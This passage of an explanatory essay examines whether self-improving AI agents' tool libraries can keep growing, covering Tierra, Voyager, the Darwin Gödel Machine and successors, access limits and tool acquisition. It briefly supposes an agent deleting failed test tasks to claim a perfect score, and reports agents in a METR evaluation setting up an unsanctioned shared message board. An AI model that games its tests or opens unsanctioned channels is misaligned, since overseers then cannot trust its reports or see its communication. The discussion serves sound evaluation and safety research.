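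The shape of a growth curve is therefore weak evidence of how the curve will continue, although a curve that has been flat for a long time is good evidence that growth has stopped under those conditions. Researchers can learn more by looking at what the new tools do. If the catalogue agent's recent tools call its earlier ones, its growth depends on what it has accumulated. If they are slightly altered copies of one parser, the count overstates how much more the agent can do. Researchers can also remove the newest tools and see whether the agent does worse on later tasks. If it doesn't, those tools aren't making the library more useful.

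### Programs that evolved and levelled off

Researchers in artificial life, who build simulated worlds in which programs reproduce and evolve, faced the same problem decades ago. Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, in which short programs copied themselves within a computer's memory. Copying errors produced variants, and those that copied themselves more successfully became more common. Ray wrote only the first program, which had 80 instructions. Much shorter parasites soon evolved that ran their neighbours' copying code instead of carrying their own. Programs that could resist the parasites evolved next. But in long runs, major innovations became rare, and later changes were mostly refinements.

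Avida, a later system, also rewards programs for performing computations. In an experiment published in 2003, Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues rewarded nine logical operations, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest, which tests whether two inputs are equal, evolved in 23 of 50 populations, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only that operation. It evolved by building on the simpler operations. However, a program that can perform all nine gains no further reward from new operations, so the list of rewards also limits this kind of growth.

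Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and colleagues developed statistics in the 1990s to distinguish continuing innovation from mere change. Each component of a system, such as a type of program, has a counter that rises for as long as the component persists. A parallel "shadow" run, in which survival is random, shows how high the counters would rise by chance. A component counts as a significant innovation only if its counter passes a threshold that would rarely be reached by chance. If new components keep passing the threshold, and the variety of components or their average activity keeps rising, the method classifies the system as unbounded.

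In their analysis, the fossil record showed this pattern, but the artificial systems they tested did not. Alastair Channon later reported that Geb, a simulated world of competing creatures, passed the test. That result is still based on a finite record, and it doesn't show that the innovations become more complex.

The same method could measure a tool library. The counter would rise each time the agent called a tool on a new task. The shadow library would have the same number of tools and calls, but the calls would be assigned at random. LEGO-Prover's library of more than 20,000 lemmas would show a lot of growth but hardly any activity.

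### An agent that sets its own tasks

*Voyager* (2023) describes an early attempt at an open-ended agent with a language model. The agent plays Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things. GPT-4 keeps proposing tasks suited to the agent's progress and current state, and writes a program for each one. If the program passes a check, the agent stores it in a library. For each new task, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion, which the agent uses along with feedback from the game to search the library for relevant programs. Later programs can call earlier ones.

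The agent obtained 63 kinds of item in 160 rounds of prompting. Without the library, its progress tended to level off in the later stages, so the stored programs seem to have helped it keep finding new items. The choice of tasks mattered even more. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's curriculum with a random one, the number of items fell by 93%, because many random tasks were too hard for the agent at that point.

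This is some evidence that tools can support further growth, but it comes from a short run with models that are now old. The number of items is an indirect measure of tools, since one general mining program could collect several materials. Minecraft has a finite list of items, so the count must eventually stop rising even if the agent keeps inventing buildings or machines. The agent chose its own tasks, but the researchers had told GPT-4 to aim for as many diverse discoveries as possible.

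### Eighty rounds of rewriting

The Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues' self-rewriting coding agent, accumulates whole versions of itself. The first version's edit tool could only display or overwrite entire files. In each round, the system picks a version from its archive. That version reads records of its own test results, proposes a feature, and adds it to its code to produce a new version. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive. In the run on SWE-bench Verified, about half of the new versions joined.

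The system usually builds on versions that score well and have few descendants, but it can choose any version in the archive. The language model's parameters stay the same, so any improvement has to come from the scaffold.

The rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench took 80 rounds. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain on the full benchmark is the better estimate, because a search that picks the best of many versions partly picks those that happened to do well on the tasks that guided it.

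Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best-scoring version | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the system made almost no progress, because one bad change made all later ones harder. When the original agent made every change, scores rose at first but soon levelled off. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. Most of the gain therefore didn't require the agent to become better at changing itself, but the other 11 points apparently did.

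The full system's best score on SWE-bench rose at least once in the last 24 of its 80 rounds. At round 56, it produced a version that scored worse than its parent, but that version's descendants outperformed all their predecessors. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the best score would have kept rising in a longer run. Such a run would have been slow, as the 80 rounds took about two weeks.

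### What the system had built

The rising scores do not measure how many tools the agent has. Among the changes that Zhang and colleagues describe, the clearest new tools are improved file editing tools, which let the agent view selected lines and replace a particular piece of text without rewriting the whole file. Other changes affected how the agent worked. For example, it made several attempts at a task, took earlier attempts into account and had a model choose the best result.

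These additions were new to the system but would hardly surprise a programmer. In their later paper *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave the first agent an edit tool that could already view selected lines and replace text. Eighty rounds of search had therefore produced some features that designers could have supplied from the start. The changes are still evidence that the stock of tools grew, but not that it grew beyond familiar kinds.

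The improvements also helped with a different model on some benchmarks, but not on others. The table shows how the first and best versions of the agent scored when Zhang and colleagues changed the model.

| Benchmark used in the search | New model | First version | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 32.0% | 33.3% |
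| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The changes found on SWE-bench helped other models, and helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than the model used in the search. Those found on Polyglot added only about one point to other models' scores, so they may mostly have compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini, which solved the Polyglot tasks during the search. The improvements also partly carried over between benchmarks. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first version's score. The agent developed on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0% for the first version.

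Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), the model that wrote all the changes, dates from 2024, and more capable models might build different tools. SWE-bench Verified is also a flawed measure. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that models had seen some of its problems in training. In an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4%, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Scores can therefore level off because of faulty tests even if agents are still improving.

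### Better ways of choosing what to build on

Several later systems keep the archive but change how the search uses it. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's own score poorly predicts how well its descendants will perform. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation between the two was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's searches and 0.44 for those of SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent.

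Their system instead judges an agent by its clade, which consists of the agent and all its descendants. It divides the number of tasks that the clade has solved by the number it has attempted:

estimated potential = successes in the clade / (successes + failures in the clade)

Suppose agent A solves 12 of 30 tasks and its descendants solve 48 of 80, while agent B solves 15 of 30 but its descendants solve only 24 of 80. B scores higher individually, but A's clade (A and its descendants together) succeeds 55% of the time and B's only 35%, so the system is more likely to build on A. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this kind of estimate correlated at 0.78 with the later success of an agent's descendants.

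With the same models and 800 test attempts each, the new system raised the score on the 60 tasks from 40.0% to 56.7%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%. This two-task difference is weak evidence that the new system finds better agents, but it did use less than half as much computing time. In a longer search on all 500 tasks, with 8,000 attempts, a stronger starting agent improved from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark not used in the search, the starting agent scored 34.8% and the resulting agent 40.1%. These gains are useful, but start and end scores don't show whether progress was slowing by the end.

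Earlier systems showed an agent a record of one failure before it rewrote itself. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sometimes gives the agent records from two tasks, so that it can look for a recurring weakness, or a record of how an agent from another branch handled the same task. In the second case, the agent tries to work out what the other did better and adapt it, rather than copying the other's code.

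Using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, this system improved from 68.3% to 78.3% on about 60 SWE-bench tasks and from 50.8% to 93.2% on about 60 Polyglot tasks. With the same model and search budget, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3% and 77.9%, respectively. The agent developed on Polyglot also did better on two other benchmarks, scoring 26.7% instead of 16.7% on SWE-bench Pro and 55.0% instead of 41.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual.

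How much each new kind of evidence contributes is less clear. Without comparisons between branches, the system scored 74.6% on Polyglot, slightly below the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses neither kind of comparison. The difference is again about two tasks, which suggests that chance can shift results by at least that much. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could afford only a few independent runs. Each main run also produced only 24 new versions, too few to show much about long-term growth.

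The final scores from these systems can look like one continuous rise, but *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) points out that the systems used different models. They also started from very different scores on SWE-bench:

| Search | Model solving the tasks | Start | End | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original run | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
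| Darwin Gödel Machine, Wang and colleagues' run | GPT-5 mini | 40.0% | 53.3% | 13.3 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | GPT-5 mini | 40.0% | 56.7% | 16.7 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% | 78.3% | 10.0 |

Much of the rise in final scores therefore comes from better starting points. Later runs gained less, but this doesn't show that self-improvement is running out, because the runs had different budgets and the remaining tasks are probably harder.

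Xia and colleagues report that Live-SWE-agent, which discards its tools after each task, outperformed the best hand-designed agents on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. This shows that an agent can do well without a growing library, but not how it would perform if it kept its tools.

### Rewriting the improvement procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure written by the designers analyses test results to choose what the agent should improve. This suits programming, but getting better at judging scientific papers doesn't make a system better at rewriting its own code. In *Hyperagents*, the agent that solves tasks and the agent that makes changes are parts of one program, and the second can rewrite both. This avoids adding another fixed agent to improve the one that makes changes, and then another to improve that one.

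Zhang and colleagues tested the system on predicting whether conferences had accepted papers and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. In the first task, the median score of the best agents rose from 0 to 0.71, where 1 means every prediction was right. In the robot task, it rose from 0.06 to 0.37. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0 on both, but reached 0.59 and 0.35 once people had adapted its fixed procedure to these tasks. The new system's lead over this adapted version was not statistically significant, so it adapted itself to the tasks roughly as well as people had adapted the original.

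Its agents also built tools for making later changes. One wrote a program that records each version's scores and calculates

trend = average of the latest five scores − average of the five before them

A positive result means scores are rising, so the agent had built a simple measure of continued growth. Another tool stored conclusions from earlier rounds. According to one entry, version 55 had rejected too many papers and version 64 was better balanced. According to another, version 66 accepted nearly everything after an over-correction. Tools like these affect how an agent improves as well as how it solves tasks.

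The researchers then moved these agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the part that makes changes and let it produce 50 new versions of the part that solves tasks. The best versions reached a median score of 0.63, compared with 0 when the original agent made the changes. Moving only the part that makes changes gave 0.62, while moving only the part that solves tasks gave 0.10. The system had therefore learned something about making improvements that was useful in a new area. However, part of the gain came from fixing the answer format, because the first versions scored zero for not using the required one.

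Growth was much smaller in a longer run. The system started from the same transferred agents but could keep rewriting the improvement procedure. After 200 rounds it reached 0.64, only one point above the result after 50 rounds with the procedure frozen. When it started from the original agent, it reached 0.61 after 200 rounds, which was not significantly different from 0.64. Earlier experience therefore seems to have sped up progress without clearly raising the level the system reached. Zhang and colleagues note that improvement gets harder at higher scores and say their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

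### Goals and tests that designers choose

All these coding systems improve on a test that people chose. If a search measures progress only by the number of tasks solved in a fixed set of 60, and starts with an agent that solves 41, the best score can rise at most 19 times. A tool that helps only with tasks outside the set earns no reward. The growth these experiments measure must therefore end, whatever the agent could do on other tasks. On Polyglot, the Mendel Gödel Machine had only about four tasks left to solve.

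Its designers' mathematical model makes the same assumption. It represents an agent as L yes-or-no design choices, d of which are wrong, and each task requires k choices to be right. The chance of solving a task is then

((L − d) / L)ᵏ

If there are 100 design choices and each task depends on getting five of them right, an agent with 20 wrong choices solves about 33% of tasks, and one with 10 wrong choices solves about 59%. An agent with every choice right solves every task and can't improve further. This model describes progress towards a fixed goal, which may be reasonable for a search for a good coding agent, but it can't represent an agent that discovers a design choice not on the list.

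Critics can go further and argue that no system selected by its designers' test can be open-ended, because it only gets better at what they wanted. EURISKO, a program from around 1980 that could rewrite its own problem-solving rules, is an early example of this dependence. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, its success relied heavily on its user, who interpreted its results and removed unproductive rules.

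An agent judged by a fixed criterion can keep inventing tools indefinitely if new problems keep arising. In biological evolution, organisms have always competed to leave descendants, but the ways they do so have kept changing because their surroundings, including other organisms, change too. A fixed criterion doesn't guarantee innovation, though. An agent rewarded for finding ever larger prime numbers would never run out of them, but it could use the same program forever. A test limits growth if the agent can exhaust it or if it never requires new methods, whoever designed it.

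Defenders of these systems can also reply that the fixed parts could become modifiable. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting a system generate new tasks as its abilities grow, and they report preliminary work on letting hyperagents change how the search selects agents. In their main experiments, people set that rule. It gives an agent with score α and n working descendants the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

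where m is the average of the three best scores. If m is 0.46, an agent with a score of 0.50 and four descendants has a weight of 0.12, while an agent with a score of 0.30 and none has a weight of 0.17. The system is therefore more likely to build on the weaker agent, because it has explored that agent less. The 10 and the choice of three scores are the sort of thing that a system could adjust for itself.

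So far, researchers have made most of the improvements to the search procedure. Wang and colleagues replaced the selection rule, Liu and colleagues changed what evidence an agent sees, and *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes another rule that compares agents in pairs before they finish their test tasks. The experiments with hyperagents are the best evidence that a system can take over some of this work.

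Letting a system rewrite its own test is riskier. An agent that solves 47 of 60 tasks could delete the 13 it fails and claim a perfect score without learning anything. It could also replace them with endless new tasks that all require the same parser. A test is informative only if it is partly outside the agent's control, even if its tasks change.

The original Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, deals with this problem by requiring proof. *Goedel Machines* describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, with no essential limits except those of computability. But it makes a change only after proving that the change would serve its current goal better than continuing to search. A history of AI called *2006* (2007) explains that the user supplies this goal at the start. The machine could not make its test easier, because an easier test would not serve the original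 goal. Although it could modify all its code, the goal it was given would still determine which changes it made. Such proofs are impractical for real coding agents, so their designers use benchmarks.

Researchers could separate the tasks an agent practises on from those used to judge it. The agent could invent its own practice tasks and change its selection rule, while researchers kept adding hidden tasks to test it. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* mentions a system, AIDE², that accepts a change to itself only after a hidden evaluation. If an agent's recent tools kept helping on new hidden tasks and kept building on older tools, that would be much better evidence of continued growth than a rising score on 60 familiar problems.

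## Limits set by access, hardware and permissions

An agent could keep adding tools to its library forever and still be unable to open a door. A program by itself only computes. To save a file, send a message or turn a motor, it has to make a request to the operating system, which passes the request to a device or another computer if the program has permission. If no motor is attached, or the other computer rejects the request, rewriting the program will not make the action possible.

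Every effect of a tool that an agent builds comes from some sequence of requests that the agent's surroundings will carry out, much as a person with a hammer still acts through what Danto called basic actions. Building tools can't take the agent beyond these requests unless some of them change which requests will be carried out. For example, an agent that can spend money might rent a faster computer, and one that can run a 3D printer might make a new gripper for a robot.

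### One program under four kinds of access

Suppose the catalogue agent builds a program that corrects misspelt author names. For each record, the program looks up the current name in an online catalogue and tries to save the corrected one. If the program can't save a correction, it adds the correction to a report.

| Access | What happens when the agent runs the program |
|---|---|
| No network connection | The report lists every correction. |
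| An account that can only read the catalogue | The report lists the corrections that the catalogue still needs. |
| An account that can edit one library's catalogue | That library's readers see the new names. |
| An account that can edit a catalogue shared by hundreds of libraries | Readers at all of those libraries see the new names. |

An agent's repertoire can grow or shrink while its stock of tools stays the same. If a librarian upgrades the agent's account from reading to editing, the agent gains a new kind of action, changing a public record, without building anything. Closing the account removes that action, even though the program that uses the account is still in the agent's tool library.

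### Hardware, permission and budget

In *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), AI agents design small robots to cross obstacles such as a wall, a gap and a rope. They can use about 3,000 parts of 132 types, one kind of custom 3D-printed part, and motors on at most four outputs. The robots follow a timed list of motor speeds without sensing anything, so a program can't respond if the robot's load shifts on a slope. The parts allow roughly 10⁶⁸ assemblies of just 25 pieces, but the same limits apply to all of them.

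People can change permissions in a moment, unlike hardware, and permissions limit an agent only if something enforces them. An agent can't read a folder that the operating system blocks unless the block has a flaw. If the agent's instructions merely tell it not to read the folder, reading it is still in its repertoire, and whether it does so depends on whether the model follows the instructions.

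An agent that lacks the hardware for a task can sometimes rely on people instead. Nehme and colleagues' agents had no hands, so people assembled their robots. Human labour was the scarce resource in this project, and using fewer tokens could not make up for it. Building, repairing and testing 135 robots took an estimated 240 hours, or nearly two hours per robot, while the agents ran 16,427 simulations, about 120 for every robot built.

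Money is a more flexible resource, since an agent can spend it on computers, accounts and other people's work. But the agent needs permission to spend it, and a new machine may take weeks to arrive.

### Acquiring tools as well as building them

Agents can extend these limits by acquiring tools that other people made. *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolMaker, a system that turns a scientific paper's public code into a tool that an agent can call. A person supplies a short task description, a link to the code, and the tool's arguments with an example value for each.

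ToolMaker installs the code and its dependencies in an isolated environment, then saves a snapshot of that environment. Next, it studies the code, writes a function for the task and runs it on the example. If the run fails or the model finds the output implausible, ToolMaker investigates the cause and rewrites the function. It starts each new attempt from the snapshot, with a summary of what went wrong before.

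The researchers tested ToolMaker on 15 tasks, most of them medical, and checked its tools on inputs it had not seen. ToolMaker built 12 tools that passed every check. OpenHands, a general software agent also using GPT-4o, built three, and its installation failed on seven tasks. ToolMaker's tools cost more, averaging $0.94 each compared with $0.15. One of ToolMaker's failures came from an unrepresentative example. A tool for analysing proteins failed when part of a sequence was masked, but a new version passed every check after the researchers added a mask to the example.

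The success rate would probably be lower on public code in general, because Wölflein and colleagues included only code they had managed to install and use themselves.

Tools that an agent acquires can also contain information it could not get by building its own. Privacy rules, for example, often keep medical data out of an agent's reach. If a hospital keeps its patients' scans private but publishes a model trained on them, an agent can download a model that it could not have trained itself, however many tokens it had. The agent's range then depends on what other people publish, so it isn't fixed, even if downloading files was always one of the agent's primitive actions, as supporters of the shortcut view can reply.

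Before an agent can acquire a tool, it has to notice that it needs one. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SciToolAgent-Evo*, tested this with a catalogue of about 500 scientific programs. Their agent started with full descriptions of half of them and only minimal descriptions of the rest. For each step of a complex task, it wrote a request for the tool it needed, then chose between a known tool and an unfamiliar one by comparing

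score = expected reward + α × uncertainty

The uncertainty is larger for a choice the agent has rarely tried in similar situations. Suppose a known tool has an expected reward of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.1, while an unfamiliar one has 0.5 and 0.4. With α at its starting value of 0.8, the scores are 0.68 and 0.82, so the agent tries the unfamiliar tool. As the agent gains experience, α falls towards 0.2. At 0.2, the scores would be 0.62 and 0.58, and the agent would use the known tool. When an unfamiliar tool leads to a success, the agent completes its description and adds it to the known ones.

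The agent had acquired 39 tools after a quarter of its training tasks, 62 after half, 69 after three quarters and 76 at the end. Growth slowed even though about 170 unfamiliar tools remained. By then, the agent's success rate at finding the unfamiliar tools its test tasks required had risen from 55% to 88%, so it may have had little need for the others. Accuracy fell from 67.2% to 51.5% when the agent did not add tools to its known set.

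These tools were all software, not laboratory instruments, and the agent's procedure has no step for installing a tool or getting permission to use it. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to find tools within a fixed catalogue, but not that it can gain access to new ones.

Public collections contain many more skills, about two million in one 2026 count. But downloading a skill doesn't give an agent the access its instructions require. For example, a skill for booking flights is of little use to an agent that can't pay.

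### Designing physical tools

A physical tool can let a robot do more with its existing motors. In *RobotSmith* (2025), Lin, Yuan and colleagues used one model to propose a tool and another to criticise it from pictures. A model then planned the robot's movements, and an optimiser adjusted the tool and the movements together, testing 20 variants in each of 50 rounds of simulation.

The robot attempted nine simulated tasks, such as lifting a bowl and flattening dough, eight times each. It succeeded in 50% of trials with the designed tools, 11.1% with tools retrieved from a collection of 3D models, and 2.8% with only its gripper. Many retrieved tools suited human hands better than a robot's gripper. A rolling pin, for instance, is hard for a robot arm to handle, but a flat board with a handle can press dough just as well. Success fell to 5% when the robot followed the model's original plan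 of movement without the optimiser. The researchers also printed some of the tools and used them on a real robot arm, but give no success rate for those trials.

In *VLMgineer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model designed tools for 12 simulated tasks and repeatedly altered and combined the best designs. The researchers measured progress on each task from 0 to 1 instead of counting successes. On average, the model's tools scored a normalised 24.3% better than everyday tools, which the researchers tried on four of the tasks. The model's tools also scored 64.7% better than tools it made from people's descriptions. That second comparison favoured the model, because only three people took part, each had five minutes per description, and their designs went through no rounds of improvement.

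Tool design doesn't require a language model. *Robot Tool Design from Scratch via Behavior-Aware Hierarchical Optimization* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser that attaches blocks of three sizes to a handle, then adjusts their shapes. The researchers printed its tools, and a real robot used them to complete all four tasks, one of which was to drive in a nail and pull out another. The optimiser chose from as many as 56 million structures, but people had specified the blocks, the rules for joining them and the measures of progress. It resembles Roli and colleagues' builder with toy bricks, except that it can also reshape its blocks.

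The agents that Nehme and colleagues tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had more freedom because they could write code for a part of any shape. In simulation, they completed 98% of the easiest tasks, 70% of the middle-level tasks and 48% of the hardest. Two search methods that lacked the models' engineering knowledge completed no tasks with the same number of simulations, and at most 20% of the easiest tasks with ten times as many. The agents' designs included robots that hung from the rope like cable cars and a spoked wheel that vaulted the wall.

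At first, passing in simulation did not mean that a design would work on real hardware. The researchers based their first simulator on published data about the parts. Fifteen designs passed in it, but none crossed the real course in 44 attempts. Tyres slipped, joints came apart, and one kind of pin held with less than a fifth of the assumed strength. Opus 5.5 then asked for measurements of the parts and used them, along with videos of the real runs, to correct the simulator.

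With the corrected simulator, 66% of the designs that passed in simulation also crossed the real course within three attempts. At the two easier levels, 73% did, and this rose to 93% after the agents saw videos of their failures and redesigned the robots. In one case, a robot's spoked wheels spun against a ridge without climbing it, although they had crossed it in simulation. The agent lowered the friction in its simulator until the robot failed there too, then designed a different drive that worked on the real course. Access to measurements and videos improved what the agents could build, even though their motors and parts stayed the same.

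### Judging an agent in advance

A test with a fixed set of tools gives a lower bound on what an agent can do if the agent can build or acquire tools afterwards. With the same access and budget, the agent can still solve any task it solved in the test, because it can ignore its new tools, and those tools may let it solve more. The bound can be far too low. GPT-4o produced 12 of the 15 scientific tools with ToolMaker, but a test with only OpenHands would have shown it producing three.

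A test that sets a lower bound on what an agent can do doesn't set one on how often it succeeds. Zhang and colleagues found that a longer list of tools made a model less accurate, so an agent could do worse in use than in the test if it has more tools. The bound also fails if the test is easier than the real task, as it was for the first 15 robots.

Testers can get a better estimate by letting the agent build and download tools during the test, with at least as large a budget as it will have in use. They could also supply tools it is likely to acquire later, including ones written by experts. Even then, they can't test it with tools nobody has made yet.

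Limits on access can put an upper bound on what an agent can do. If an agent's only account can read a catalogue but not edit it, the agent can't change a record, whatever programs it writes. This holds only if the catalogue enforces the restriction and the agent has no other route to the records, such as a librarian who will make changes on request. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents in an evaluation had set up an unsanctioned shared message board. Testers therefore need to check what an agent can reach as well as what they meant to give it, and to repeat the check whenever someone gives the agent a new account, device or source of money.

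### Whether tool libraries can only grow

In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) claim that once a dangerous tool enters an agent's library and proves useful, it persists in every later version of the agent. They call this an "irreversible capability ratchet". If they are right, an agent that has become more dangerous since its last test can't become safer again by losing tools.

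The survey describes creating, selecting, refining and reusing tools in a library. None of these operations deletes a tool, so the claim is plausible for a library limited to them, but other libraries, including MUSE-Autoskill's, allow deletion. According to the survey, people can reverse changes to text but can't precisely undo changes to a model's parameters. Since programs are text, an agent's owner could restore an earlier version of the library from a backup.

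Ordinary pruning, which removes failing or unused tools, does not fully answer the claim, because the claim is about tools that prove useful. Pruning would keep a dangerous tool that works well and runs every day. Someone would have to recognise the danger and delete the tool despite its usefulness. Even then, copies may remain in other agents' libraries or in later tools that include the same code. The agent may also be able to write the tool again, but that would be due to the model's abilities, not an inability to shrink the library.

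The ratchet therefore reasonably describes what happens when usefulness alone decides which tools an agent keeps, but it can be reversed. People can also disable a dangerous tool without finding it if the tool depends on access that they can revoke. If the owner of a catalogue closes an agent's editing account, no program that relies on the account can change records, including hidden copies and any new version the agent writes.
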